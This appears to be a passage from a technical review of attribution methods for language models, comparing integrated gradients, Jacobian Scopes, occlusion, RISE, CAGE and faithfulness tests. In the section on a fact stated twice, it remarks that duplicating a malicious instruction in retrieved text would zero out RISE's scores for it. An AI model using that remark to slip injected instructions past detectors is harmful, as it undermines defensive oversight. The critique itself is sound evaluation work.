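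They then plotted the gradients at separate points on the path. When the embeddings were at only about 1% of their real values, the gradients were concentrated on the first few positions and fell off roughly exponentially with distance from the start. These gradients were also very large, so they dominated the average. Further along the path, the highest values were often on function words such as "and". The pattern resembled the plain gradient only near the real input.

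Part of this may come from how the study turned vectors into scores. It took the length of each token's vector of products, whereas the standard procedure adds the products up. The difference matters because transformers repeatedly rescale vectors to a standard length. Take a token with two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and an output that depends only on their direction:

$$f = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

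At the real input (1, 1), the two products are 0.35 and −0.35. At 5% of the real input, the slopes are 20 times as steep, so the products are 7.1 and −7.1. They sum to 0 at both points because scaling the input doesn't change $f$, but the length of the vector they form grows from 0.5 to 10. Adding up the products would therefore cancel some of the large values near zero. Real networks add a small constant when they rescale, so the cancellation would be incomplete, and some of the pile-up on early tokens would probably remain.

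### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues propose to drop the path and use only gradients at the real input. Their method, Jacobian Scopes, starts from the vector $y$ that the model turns into logits. The Jacobian $J_t = \partial y / \partial x_t$ is the table of slopes of $y$ with respect to the embedding of token $t$. Choose a direction $v$, and the token's score is

$$\lVert v^\top J_t \rVert$$

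This is the most that a small change in the embedding could move $y$ in direction $v$, per unit of change. Like the plain gradient, it takes only one backward pass. There are three versions, which differ in the choice of $v$:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the row of the matrix $W$ that produces the target's logit. The score is then the length of the plain gradient of that logit, so this version is an old method under a new name.
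- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change in $y$ alters the next-token probabilities most. This is the leading eigenvector of $W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W$, where $p$ is the list of probabilities.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of $y$ itself. Making $y$ longer multiplies all logits by the same factor, which makes the model more confident without changing its ranking of tokens.

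Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope need no target token. This is useful in translation, where several next words may be equally good and choosing one to score would be arbitrary. But the scores of all three versions are lengths, so they have no sign. Temperature Scope also gave higher scores to the earliest numbers when Llama-3.2 continued a random series, which Liu and colleagues attribute to attention sinks.

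### Deletion results for six models

The study compared these methods on two tasks that require using distant text. LAMBADA contains story passages whose last word people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. IWSLT2017 contains German sentences from TED talks followed by English translations, and the model had to predict the last English word. Liu and colleagues ran their deletion test, which replaces the top-scoring tokens with zeros, on 1,000 passages from each. The table gives the AOPC, where more negative is better. A random ranking scored between −0.18 and −0.42.

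| Model | LAMBADA: integrated gradients | LAMBADA: gradient times input | LAMBADA: Fisher Scope | Translation: integrated gradients | Translation: gradient times input | Translation: Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.32 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.08 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.17 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.77 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.38 |
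| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.41 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.67 | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.81 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.20 |

Integrated gradients is far behind on Llama-3.2 3B and Gemma-3 1B. It matches gradient times input on the Qwen models and clearly beats every other method on Gemma-3 4B translation. The best of the three Scopes beats the better of the two older methods by a statistically significant margin in 10 of the 12 model-task pairs.

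Liu and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients performs poorly for large language models, but their results support a narrower conclusion. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the method does worse on the larger Llama than on the smaller one, but better on the larger Gemma than on the smaller one. The largest model they tested has 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model in 2026. Most importantly, they tested only an all-zeros baseline, which also blanks out the start marker that serves as the attention sink. A baseline that kept this token might give quite different results.

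The results also depend on the filler used in the deletion test. When the researchers replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros, integrated gradients lost its lead on Gemma-3 4B translation (−0.42, against −0.43 for gradient times input and −0.48 for Temperature Scope). Its deficit on Gemma-3 1B also disappeared, with all the methods within 0.02 of one another. It still trailed on Llama-3.2 3B, scoring −0.77 on LAMBADA against −1.32 for gradient times input. The safest reading is that a path from zeros is a bad choice for the Llama-3.2 models, is no better than a single gradient for the Qwen models, and gives results on Gemma that depend on the test.

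### Scores on the most recent token

Scores can also concentrate at the other end of the text. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) divided the internal vectors of GPT-2 Small into parts and tried to find out what each part encodes. They used integrated gradients with 10 steps to estimate how much each input token contributed to the similarity between one part of the vector at some position and a reference vector. They warn that the scores are "usually too concentrated at the most recent token".

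They give no figures for this, and in some cases the concentration on recent tokens may be correct. In the layer they describe in full, five of the eleven parts mostly encode the last few tokens, so a faithful method should give those tokens high scores. The warning matters for parts that depend on distant text, such as one that encodes whether the current word has appeared before.

The setup also favours recent tokens. The vector at each position starts as the embedding of the token there, so that token affects the target directly, while all others affect it only through attention. Huang and Hahn also froze the attention weights at their values for the real text, because this gave more plausible scores. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, and the model predicts "B". With frozen weights, only "B" gets credit, although the attention to "B" depended on both occurrences of "A".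 Freezing also keeps attention from shifting near the zero end of the path, which may be why they saw no concentration of attribution on the first tokens. Whether integrated gradients favours early or late text therefore depends on the target, the baseline and what the user holds constant.

Subject-verb agreement provides a simple test of whether attribution methods capture long-range dependencies, and researchers have used it since the days of LSTMs. In "The keys to the cabinet in the hall are missing", the verb is plural because of "keys", although two singular nouns are closer to it. If the target is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and the model follows the grammar, "keys" should get a high positive score, and "cabinet" and "hall" should get scores near or below zero. If the target is the logit of "are" alone, "hall" could score highly just because a verb is likely to come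 next.

Like the rules of Yin and Neubig, agreement tests assume that the model relies on the same word a linguist would. If the model writes "is" because of "hall", a faithful method should highlight "hall". The tests are therefore most informative when the model gets the verb right, but even then it may have relied on another word with the same grammatical number. The tests also cover only dependencies within a single sentence.

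### Finding the passage behind an answer

For longer texts, researchers need cases in which they know where an answer came from. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) created such cases in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* by contradicting what models had memorised. For example, a model completes "Newport County A.F.C. is headquartered in" with "Newport". The researchers then add a passage that places the football club in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", the answer must come from the passage, whereas "Newport" would come from memory. In other versions, the passage is about an unrelated organisation, or there are two passages with different false answers.

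They tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. For integrated gradients, they used 10 steps and a baseline of padding tokens, and attributed the logit of the answer's first token. They compared integrated gradients with occlusion, with the attention weights of one head in the last layer, and with a new method called MechLight. MechLight finds the attention head that most increases the answer's logit relative to the rival answer's, and shows where that head attends.

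The first measure is how much the five highest scores in the passage reduce uncertainty about whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. The second is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the answer token, so 1 would mean that "Ankara" always came first. These are the results with one contradictory passage:

| Method | Uncertainty removed about the source | Reciprocal rank of the answer token |
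|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 19.8% | 0.175 |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 0.345 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | 0.310 |
| Attention weights | about 9% | 0.147 |

Integrated gradients typically ranked "Ankara" in the passage among the top few tokens, but its scores gave almost no indication of whether the model had used the passage. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues divided each set of scores by the sum of its absolute values. The rescaled scores show how the tokens compare with one another but not how much the passage changed the output. The passage also makes up most of the input, so some of its tokens will rank highly whether or not the model used it.

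A better setup would use the logit of "Ankara" minus the logit of "Newport" as the target, and the same question with a neutral passage of equal length as the baseline. By completeness, the scores of the passage tokens would then add up to exactly the change that the passage caused in the target. A user who only wants to know whether the passage changed the answer could skip attribution and run the model on both inputs. The comparison with MechLight is also uneven, because MechLight had the rival answer as a contrast and integrated gradients did not.

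All the methods got worse as passages got longer. On ConflictQA, the dataset with the longest passages, they often failed to rank the answer token in the top ten. Sun and colleagues looked at cases where the model copied the answer from the passage but the five highest-scoring tokens did not include it. In short passages, the highest scores often went to punctuation or to openers such as "The" and "Fact:". In long passages, they often went to names and descriptions next to the answer, which a reader might still find useful. Question words such as "who" sometimes scored highly in both short and long passages.

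With two long passages, occlusion and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage, next to the question, even when the answer came from the earlier one. The two attention-based methods tended to favour the earlier passage. These tendencies persisted when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages, so position mattered regardless of content. They leave open whether the methods cause this or the models really are more sensitive to nearby text, even when they copy from further away. The opposite tendencies show that at least one family of methods is misleading, since both explained the same answers.

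### A fact stated twice

Long inputs often repeat themselves. Several search results may report the same fact, and a user may restate an instruction. Let $a$ be 1 if the first statement of a fact is present and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be the same for the second. A model that needs the fact only once could compute

$$f = a + b - ab$$

The output is 1 if at least one of the two statements is present. Occlusion gives each a score of 0, because the output stays at 1 when only one is removed. Along the path from an empty text, the slope for each statement is $1 - \alpha$, which averages ½, so integrated gradients gives each a score of ½, as do Shapley values. The plain gradient at the real input is 0 for both.

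The 0 means that the model did not need this particular copy, while the ½ is a fair share of the credit for it. The effect of the fact itself is 1, which occlusion finds only if it removes both copies together.

Sharing credit also distorts rankings. If a text states the fact ten times, integrated gradients gives each statement 0.1. A separate remark that occurs once and adds 0.2 to the output then ranks above all ten, although the fact has five times the remark's effect. A user who reads only the top of the list could miss the main reason for the output because the text repeats it.

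Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, worry about the opposite error, in which repetition makes a source look more important than it is. In their example, a traveler asks the way to a café. Person A says to turn left, B repeats this, and C says to turn right. The traveler turns left. The researchers think a good explanation should credit A and give almost no credit to C or to B, who added no information.

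Their method, RISE, divides the input into units, such as instructions or retrieved passages, and scores each by what it adds to the rest:

$$\Delta_i = I(C_i;\, \hat{T} \mid C_{\setminus i})$$

Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing unit $C_i$ reduces our uncertainty about the output $\hat{T}$ when we already know all the other units, $C_{\setminus i}$. RISE then divides each $\Delta_i$ by the sum of all the $\Delta$ values.

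This formula doesn't give the answer they want for the café. If we know B, A adds nothing, and vice versa. Both therefore score 0, as with occlusion, and the left turn is left unexplained. Sengupta and colleagues prove that exact duplicates both score 0, but they also state that adding a redundant unit leaves the original units' scores unchanged. These claims contradict each other, because if A is the only unit, it scores about 1, and adding a copy of A reduces that score to 0.

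The problem is serious for one of the uses they propose, detecting malicious instructions hidden in retrieved text. An attacker who inserted the same instruction twice would reduce each copy's score to 0, even if the instruction controlled the output. Grouping units with the same content before scoring them would avoid this, but it is difficult to decide which units have the same meaning because real repetitions are usually paraphrases.

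### Reasoning through generated text

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps become part of the input for later ones, so a sentence in the prompt can affect the answer entirely through generated text. Suppose the prompt has three sentences: Tom has 3 boxes, each box holds 4 pens, and he gives away 2 pens. The model first writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then answers "12 − 2 = 10". An attribution for the answer could give 0.7 to the intermediate step and 0.3 to the third sentence. If we discard the 0.7 to keep only the scores for the prompt, the first two sentences appear to have had no effect.

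Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass the discarded score back to its sources. Their framework, CAGE, works with any attribution method that can score earlier text:

1. For each generated token or sentence, score everything that came before it, including the text generated so far.
2. Set negative scores to zero, and divide the rest by their sum so that they add up to 1. The results fill one row of a matrix $A$.
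3. Add up the influence over all routes from the prompt to the output, multiplying the scores along each route.

In matrix form, the last step is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term contains direct influence, the second contains influence through one intermediate step, and so on. The sum has an end because text can influence only what comes after it. In the example, suppose that the step "3 × 4 = 12" got half its score from each of the first two sentences. They then receive 0.35 each, the third sentence keeps its 0.3, and the prompt scores add up to 1.

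Walker and Ewetz tested this on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with five attribution methods. One set of problems consisted of school mathematics with irrelevant sentences inserted. "Coverage" was the share of the necessary sentences that got between half and one and a half times an equal share of the score. The researchers also deleted sentences in order of their scores and measured the area under the curve of the model's output probability, where lower is better. These are the results for integrated gradients with 20 steps:

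| Model | Coverage, direct scores only | Coverage with CAGE | Deletion area, direct scores only | Deletion area with CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.551 | 0.635 | 0.257 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.429 | 0.412 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.382 | 0.414 | 0.310 | 0.297 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.204 | 0.196 |

CAGE improved every deletion result for integrated gradients and the other four attribution methods, both on these problems and on two further datasets. It improved coverage for integrated gradients on two models and barely changed it on the other two. Coverage improved far more for methods that replace whole sentences. With the simplest of these, it rose from 0.191 to 0.442 on Qwen 3 4B.

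The best method to start from depends on the measure. On Qwen 3 8B, integrated gradients had the best coverage of the five methods but a worse deletion result than sentence replacement, which reached 0.154 with CAGE. Coverage is weaker evidence of faithfulness than deletion because it is higher when attribution is spread evenly over the sentences a person needs to solve the problem, and a model may use those sentences unevenly or take a shortcut.

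The consistent gains on deletion are good evidence that direct scores miss real influence. Whether CAGE divides that influence correctly is less certain. If an intermediate step lists 12 pens and 5 boxes and the answer uses only the pens, the prompt sentence about boxes still gets credit because it influenced the step. This is more likely when the units are whole sentences, as they were in these tests. Discarding negative scores also removes any sentence that counted against a step, which a user would want to see after a "not" or a "but". Walker and Ewetz report that keeping negative scores made the results worse, because the signs flip and values cancel as they pass through several steps.

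One of Walker and Ewetz's examples shows how easily readers can over-interpret such a graph. A model had to list three of five facts from its prompt and chose the second, third and fifth. When applied to the last two items on this list, CAGE also gave credit to the second fact. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of what it had already listed. They may be right, but CAGE would give the same credit if the first item had influenced the later ones in another way, such as by setting the format.

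### The cost of long inputs

Occlusion takes 10,001 runs of the model for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. Integrated gradients takes one run per step, however long the text is, so it needs much less computation for long inputs. Each run still takes more computation as the text grows, since attention compares every token with every earlier one. Each run also needs a backward pass, which requires keeping intermediate results in memory.

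Computation time grows mainly with the length of the output. Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for a forward pass and 0.027 seconds for a backward pass on a short translation prompt, using one workstation graphics card. At that speed, 20 steps take about two seconds for one target token. Explaining each token of a 500-token answer separately would take 10,000 forward and backward passes, or about 16 minutes. Using the summed log probability of the answer as the target requires only 20 passes, but the result includes only the prompt's direct influence. CAGE needs a separate set of scores for every generated unit, which is one reason to use sentences as the units instead of tokens.

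Researchers may be tempted to use few steps to reduce this computation. The studies by Liu, Huang, Sun, Walker and their colleagues used 10 or 20, at or below the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient. Where gradients are very steep near the baseline, as in Llama-3.2, so few steps may estimate the integral poorly. Some of the errors on long texts could therefore come from the approximation.

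Scoring whole passages by occlusion first, then applying integrated gradients only within those that matter, takes less computation. With 50 passages, the first stage takes 51 runs. But if two passages contain the same fact, both score 0, and integrated gradients is not applied to either.

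## Tests of whether attributions reflect what the model computed

The correct attribution scores for a trained model are unknown, so every test of faithfulness needs a substitute for them. Most studies delete the top-scoring tokens and measure how much the model's output falls. Others retrain the model without those tokens, plant a known cause in the data, or prove limits on what the scores can reveal. At best, integrated gradients finds at least 99% of planted tokens, and at worst it ranks tokens less accurately than a random order.

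### Text with holes in it

Suppose an explanation marks the 40 most important words in a 200-word review. A sufficiency test gives the classifier only those 40 words. The classifier learned from whole sentences, so its output for 40 disconnected words may depend on how it responds to fragmented text as much as on which words were kept. A comprehensiveness test, which removes the 40 words and keeps the rest, has the same weakness, because removing even a random fifth of a review can lower the output.

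Masks don't solve this for most chatbot models. For the instruction-tuned Gemma that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested, over 90% of masked sentences were abnormal.

Studies still rank methods this way. In *PR-XAI*, Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026) compared a new method with 13 older ones, including integrated gradients, on five text datasets. Their main measures replace 10 to 90% of the tokens with the mask token and record how much the probability of the predicted class falls. The new method came first on most of the datasets. BERT was trained with the mask token, but a review that is 90% masks is very different from its training data. The ranking might also change with a different replacement, as it did when Liu and colleagues switched from zeros to padding on Gemma-3.

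### Random highlights as a yardstick

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare the highlighted tokens with random ones, which suffer from the same damage. Their test works like this:

1. Keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, and delete or replace the rest.
2. Measure how much of the prediction survives, as $\frac{f(r) - f(\emptyset)}{f(x) - f(\emptyset)}$, where $f(r)$ is the output for the altered text and $f(\emptyset)$ is the output for an empty one.
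3. Do the same for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size.
4. Record the share of random sets that the highlighted tokens beat. The average of this share over all examples is the win rate.

A random ranking should have a win rate of about 50%. Besides plain deletion, the test uses "retrieval infill", which fills the gaps with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that would reveal the label.

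In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive and an empty text 0.50. The explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting everything else leaves "gorgeous seductive", which scores 0.72. This preserves 79% of the original score's rise above that of the empty text, and the highlights beat 92% of the random sets. Infill produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61. This preserves only 39% of the rise, and the highlights beat 68% of the random sets. Neither result is natural English, although Basu and Chakraborty offer infill as the more natural option. Comparing the two is still useful because they damage the text in different ways.

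They tested attention weights and the plain gradient on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were short and long film reviews (SST2 and IMDB), news topics, and e-SNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These are some of the win rates for attention:

| Model and task | Deletion (%) | Infill (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 |
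| Qwen2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, SST2 | 60.6 | 52.4 |
| GPT-2, IMDB | 44.0 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.2, IMDB | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5, IMDB | 94.9 | 96.3 |

The first row would be strong evidence of faithfulness under one removal method and no evidence under the other. Basu and Chakraborty treat a win rate above 55% as positive evidence. Switching the removal method moved the win rate across that threshold in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

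On long reviews, attention's win rate under deletion was near or below chance for three of the seven models, but 84 to 95% for Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen2.5. Infill gave higher win rates than deletion for four of the seven, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very little of it intact.

Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation "anti-faithful" if its win rate is below 50%. Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method met this definition, and 14 of the 18 involved the gradient. The label is too harsh for many of them, because a method that ranked tokens at random would fall below 50% about half the time, and 9 of the 18 are between 45 and 50%. Some individual examples are clear failures, however. For a phrase with "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient in Llama-3.1 ranked "a" first and ignored the adjectives, and it lost to every random set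 under both methods of removal.

The lowest of the 18 win rates was 29.5%, for the gradient in GPT-2 on e-SNLI. When Basu and Chakraborty tried three wordings of the prompt for this combination, the win rate ranged from 14.7% to 68.6%. GPT-2 was right on 31 to 34% of the examples, which is chance level with three labels. Because the model was guessing, there was little evidence behind its answers for an explanation to identify.

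The GPT-2 results also show why masks are a bad choice for next-token predictors. On short reviews, attention had a win rate of 59.8% when tokens were deleted and about 13% when they were replaced with masks or padding. The win rate counts a tie as a loss, so attention may score low with masks because the masked texts all produce nearly the same meaningless output.

Basu and Chakraborty did not test integrated gradients on any of these seven models, citing memory limits for the larger ones. They tested it only on BERT, using five datasets and 100 random sets per example. Its highlights did not significantly beat random ones on any example in any dataset. They nevertheless describe its results on BERT-type models as strong.

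The reported rates of 0% are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem. With 100 random sets, an example's p-value, the chance that random tokens would do as well, cannot be lower than 1/101. Basu and Chakraborty also describe a correction for testing hundreds of examples at once, under which no example counts as significant unless about a tenth of them reach that minimum. The reported rate therefore cannot be between 0 and about 10%, and a method could beat all 100 random sets on 9% of the examples and still get 0%.

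On short reviews, keeping the top fifth of tokens preserved 49% of BERT's prediction with integrated gradients and 39% with the plain gradient. On long reviews, integrated gradients preserved 15% and the plain gradient 52%. So integrated gradients gave a weak signal on long reviews, at least for BERT.

A separate experiment shows that raw scores can mislead without a random comparison. Basu and Chakraborty removed steps from the written reasoning of ten large models and judged the results by both ordinary comprehensiveness and the win rate. The two verdicts differed in 53 of 120 comparisons, and in 49 of these only comprehensiveness was favourable. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.86 because removing almost anything hurt the output, but the win rate was 20%.

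### Filling the gap with every possible token

A more careful way to remove a token is to leave it unspecified. The score that Shilpika and colleagues propose for token $i$ of a prompt $p$ with response $r$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p_{\setminus i})}$$

where $p_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt with any token at all in position $i$. To compute the denominator, they put every token in the vocabulary into that position, find the probability of the response each time, and weight it by how likely that token is given the rest of the prompt. The result is a version of occlusion whose fillers mostly suit the sentence. It also takes a huge amount of computation, because vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

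They compared the method with five others on six models, from GPT-2 with 137 million parameters to Qwen3 with 1.7 billion. They did not test integrated gradients, and the most similar method they tested was gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at points between a baseline and the input. They report that the new method was the best or close to the best in most cases. But they used only seven prompts, and their deletion tests replace tokens, much as the new method does to compute its scores. The results are therefore weak evidence for how the methods rank, and almost no evidence about integrated gradients.

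One of their four measures, infidelity, deserves wider use. It removes random sets of tokens and checks whether the scores predict the size of the change:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_R\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in R} s_i - \big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the set of removed tokens, $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over the random sets. Zero is a perfect result.

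Infidelity can distinguish the composing model of "not good", $f = g - 2ng$, from the shortcut model, $f = -n$. Integrated gradients gives "not" a score of −1 and "good" a score of 0 in both. In the shortcut model, the scores of the removed words sum to $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})$ for every deletion, so infidelity is 0. In the composing model, this difference is −2 for removing "not", −1 for removing "good" and −1 for removing both, while the summed scores are −1, 0 and −1. The squared errors are 1, 1 and 0, so infidelity is ⅔ if the three deletions are equally likely.

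Occlusion scores of −2 and −1 do worse here. Each is right for its own deletion, but their sum of −3 is wrong for removing both words, so infidelity is 4/3. The best possible pair of scores, −4/3 and −⅓, still has an infidelity of 4/9 because one score per token cannot express the interaction between the words. A poor result on this measure can therefore mean either that the attribution method is bad or that one score per token is too little for this model.

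### Retraining after deletion

Another way to keep damaged text from confusing a model is to train a new model on damaged text. Image researchers introduced this test as ROAR ("remove and retrain"), and Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted it to language in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They mask the top-scoring 10% of tokens throughout the dataset, retrain, measure performance, and repeat with larger shares. If performance falls further than with random masking, the top-scoring tokens carried useful information.

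The basic test fails when a text contains redundant evidence. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful method might highlight only "great" because the model used only that word. When "great" is masked, the retrained model can learn from "liked" instead, so performance stays high. Madsen and colleagues' recursive ROAR therefore recomputes the scores after each round of retraining. The retrained model relies on "liked", so a faithful method should highlight that word, and the next round masks it.

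Their summary number is the area between the performance curves for random masking and for the method. They express it as a percentage of the largest possible area, which a method would reach if its first round of masking destroyed performance completely. Zero is no better than random, and a negative number is worse. These are the results for RoBERTa:

| Dataset | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
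|---|---|---|---|
| SST (short film reviews) | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Anemia (medical records) | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes (medical records) | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-1 (artificial questions) | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

Integrated gradients was the best of the three methods on film reviews and sentence pairs, but the plain gradient did better on the other five datasets with about a fiftieth of the computation. Results also varied with the type of model, and on SNLI integrated gradients scored −13.9 for an LSTM and 56.7 for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues used 50 steps and an all-zeros baseline, and a different baseline might change the ranking.

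Part of the −27.9 may come from a flaw in the test, which Madsen and colleagues call class leakage. The scores explain the correct label, so masking can reveal that label. If "bad" is strong evidence for negative reviews, the test masks it in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. On bAbI-3, performance did rise slightly once 60% of the tokens were masked. According to Madsen and colleagues, leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

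Retraining also means that the test measures how useful the highlighted tokens are to newly trained models of the same kind, whereas a user wants to know what one particular model did. A ranking based only on how strongly each word is associated with each label in the data could do well on this test, even though it involves no model. The results for film reviews are therefore good evidence that integrated gradients finds informative words, but weaker evidence that it finds the words a given network used.

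*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) removes the need for retraining by including masked texts in the model's fine-tuning data ("masked fine-tuning"). The test then masks the top-scoring tokens, recomputes the scores and repeats until every token is masked. At each stage, a separate check confirms that the masked text still resembles the data the model was trained on. The test counts a method as faithful only if masking its top-scoring tokens lowers performance more than masking random tokens. The model tested is the same one that people will use, but only if its developers applied masked fine-tuning. The paper also argues that occlusion is valid only for models trained this way.

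### Planted causes

Researchers can also plant a known cause in the data and check whether the attribution scores are high for the tokens responsible. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* adds artificial examples to a real dataset, making it 20% larger. Each is a copy of a real text with special tokens inserted at random positions and a label that depends only on those tokens. The label is determined by a single token, by the order of two tokens, or by a "token in context", which counts only if a second special token is also present. For the two-token rules, some ordinary texts also received one of the special tokens but kept their labels, so a model could not rely on one token alone.

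The models are almost perfectly accurate on texts with planted tokens, which confirms that they use the rules. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average. The main score is the share of planted tokens that a method ranks at the top.

Models learn similar rules from real data. The study cites earlier work in which BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A developer would want an explanation to reveal such a rule, but methods can disagree completely. When four common methods were applied to a review that mentions Eastwood, one gave the name the highest score, one gave it a middling score, and two gave it the lowest.

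Integrated gradients found between 14% and 99% of the planted tokens in BERT, depending on the baseline and the rule. The method therefore can't be trusted with default settings, but 99% is a very good result, since picking one token at random from a 20-token sentence would be right 5% of the time.

Even an accuracy of 100% shows only that the planted tokens determine the class, not that every other word leaves the logit unchanged, so the test can check only the top of a ranking. When the class depends on the order of two planted tokens, a method gets full marks for ranking both at the top, even though its scores don't show that their order matters. The study also expresses doubt that people could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights. Madsen and colleagues consider planted tokens the most valid of the earlier tests they reviewed, but point out that a model may behave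 very differently on texts without them.

Sun and colleagues applied the same idea to next-token predictors in experiments with false passages. Integrated gradients usually ranked the copied answer near the top but barely showed whether the model had used the passage. With two contradictory passages, the average reciprocal rank of the answer was 0.436 for integrated gradients, 0.526 for MechLight and 0.162 for attention weights.

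Sun and colleagues give two answers to whether methods that do well on deletion tests also do well when the cause is known. In one place they find it surprising that integrated gradients and attention are so uninformative, because both score highly on deletion measures. Later they say that the better results of occlusion and MechLight confirm a possible link between the two kinds of test. If the first statement is right, a good deletion score gave users false confidence that a method showed where the answer came from.

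### The impossibility theorem

These tests all measure how a method does on particular models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, instead ask what anyone could conclude from the scores alone about how a model behaves near a given input. An example is whether the model's output would rise, fall or stay the same if a loan applicant's income rose a little.

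A model with one input is enough to show the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the real input 1. Each of these models follows straight lines between the points given and keeps its last slope beyond 1:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Score of the input | Effect of a small increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | rises |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | falls |
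| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| D | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | rises |

Completeness requires each score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. A score of 0.5 can therefore come from an output that rises, falls or stays the same. A score of 0 doesn't mean the input has no effect, as D shows.

The theorem generalises this. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. There are two further assumptions:

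- The input can vary continuously within the neighbourhood, and at least part of the baseline lies outside it.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and follow simple straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Now suppose a user must decide from the scores whether a model fits claim 1 ("the output rises") or claim 2 ("the output falls"). Let specificity be the probability of correctly accepting claim 1 in the worst case, among all models for which it is true. Let sensitivity be the same for claim 2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

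$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

for every rule the user could follow. Tossing a coin gives ½ and ½, which already reaches this limit.

The proof builds two models that get the same score, although one rises inside the neighbourhood and the other falls. Each model depends on only one input, so linearity and completeness force that input's score to equal the model's output at the real input minus its output at the baseline. The baseline is outside the neighbourhood, so the output there can be set to give any score, whatever the model does inside the neighbourhood.

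This is a worst-case result, and attributions may be more reliable for trained networks than for the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this and also consider averages. For models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve and an input of 1, they state that the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. This claim is correct if the baseline inputs average zero, but not for every baseline they allow. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0.8, the score and the slope disagree in sign for only about 2% of the models, because the baseline is close to the input.

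They also trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and compared the attribution scores with how the network's output changed when they altered an input slightly. Integrated gradients and Shapley values predicted these changes about as well as guessing. Simpler local methods, such as the plain gradient, could do better on tabular data, but on images they were also close to guessing. None of the datasets contained text.

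The first assumption needs some care for language, because embeddings can vary continuously but a user can only swap one token for another. The nearest equivalent of a small change is a substitution such as "great" for "good". A positive score for "good" with a mask baseline doesn't show whether "great" would raise the output further. If the model only adds up its words, the score exactly measures the effect of "good" being present rather than absent. If words interact, the score can get this effect wrong, as in the composing model, where "good" scores 0 although deleting it changes the output.

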